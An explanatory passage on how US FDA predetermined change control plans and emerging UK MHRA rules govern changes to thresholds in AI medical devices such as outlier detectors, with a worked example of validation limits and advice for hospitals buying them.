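A new threshold can change how safely a medical device works, so the manufacturer may need a regulator's permission to introduce it. In the United States, manufacturers can describe future changes in a "predetermined change control plan", which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews together with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. After the device is on the market, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in their legal summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

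For an outlier detector, such a plan might allow a threshold based on at least 1,000 checked local images, provided the false-alarm rate on 400 others is between 2.5% and 7.5%. It could also require a minimum catch rate on known outliers, because a detector could meet the false-alarm limit and still miss 95% of the unseen disease.

The plan is optional. In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the previous edition, FDA officials explained that a change needs no new submission if the plan includes it, the manufacturer follows the planned method and the result meets the performance criteria. If the local test gave 9% false alarms in the example above, the manufacturer couldn't introduce the threshold under the plan. That edition, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, treats a failure to meet the criteria as a deviation and says that significant changes made outside the plan will probably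 need a new submission. It also recommends telling users about changes, for example through a version history. These rules are addressed to manufacturers, so before buying a detector, a hospital should ask who may change its threshold and how.

The UK medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, supports such plans, but its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* notes that the country's 2002 device regulations don't yet formally provide for them. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* lists the plans and the monitoring of devices already on sale among the critical, unresolved problems found in its pilot scheme. Draft regulations would introduce formal plans for software, including AI, according to a trade body's summary, Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*. Manufacturers could then make changes within an approved plan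 without a fresh assessment each time, if they supported the changes with risk management and data from devices in use.
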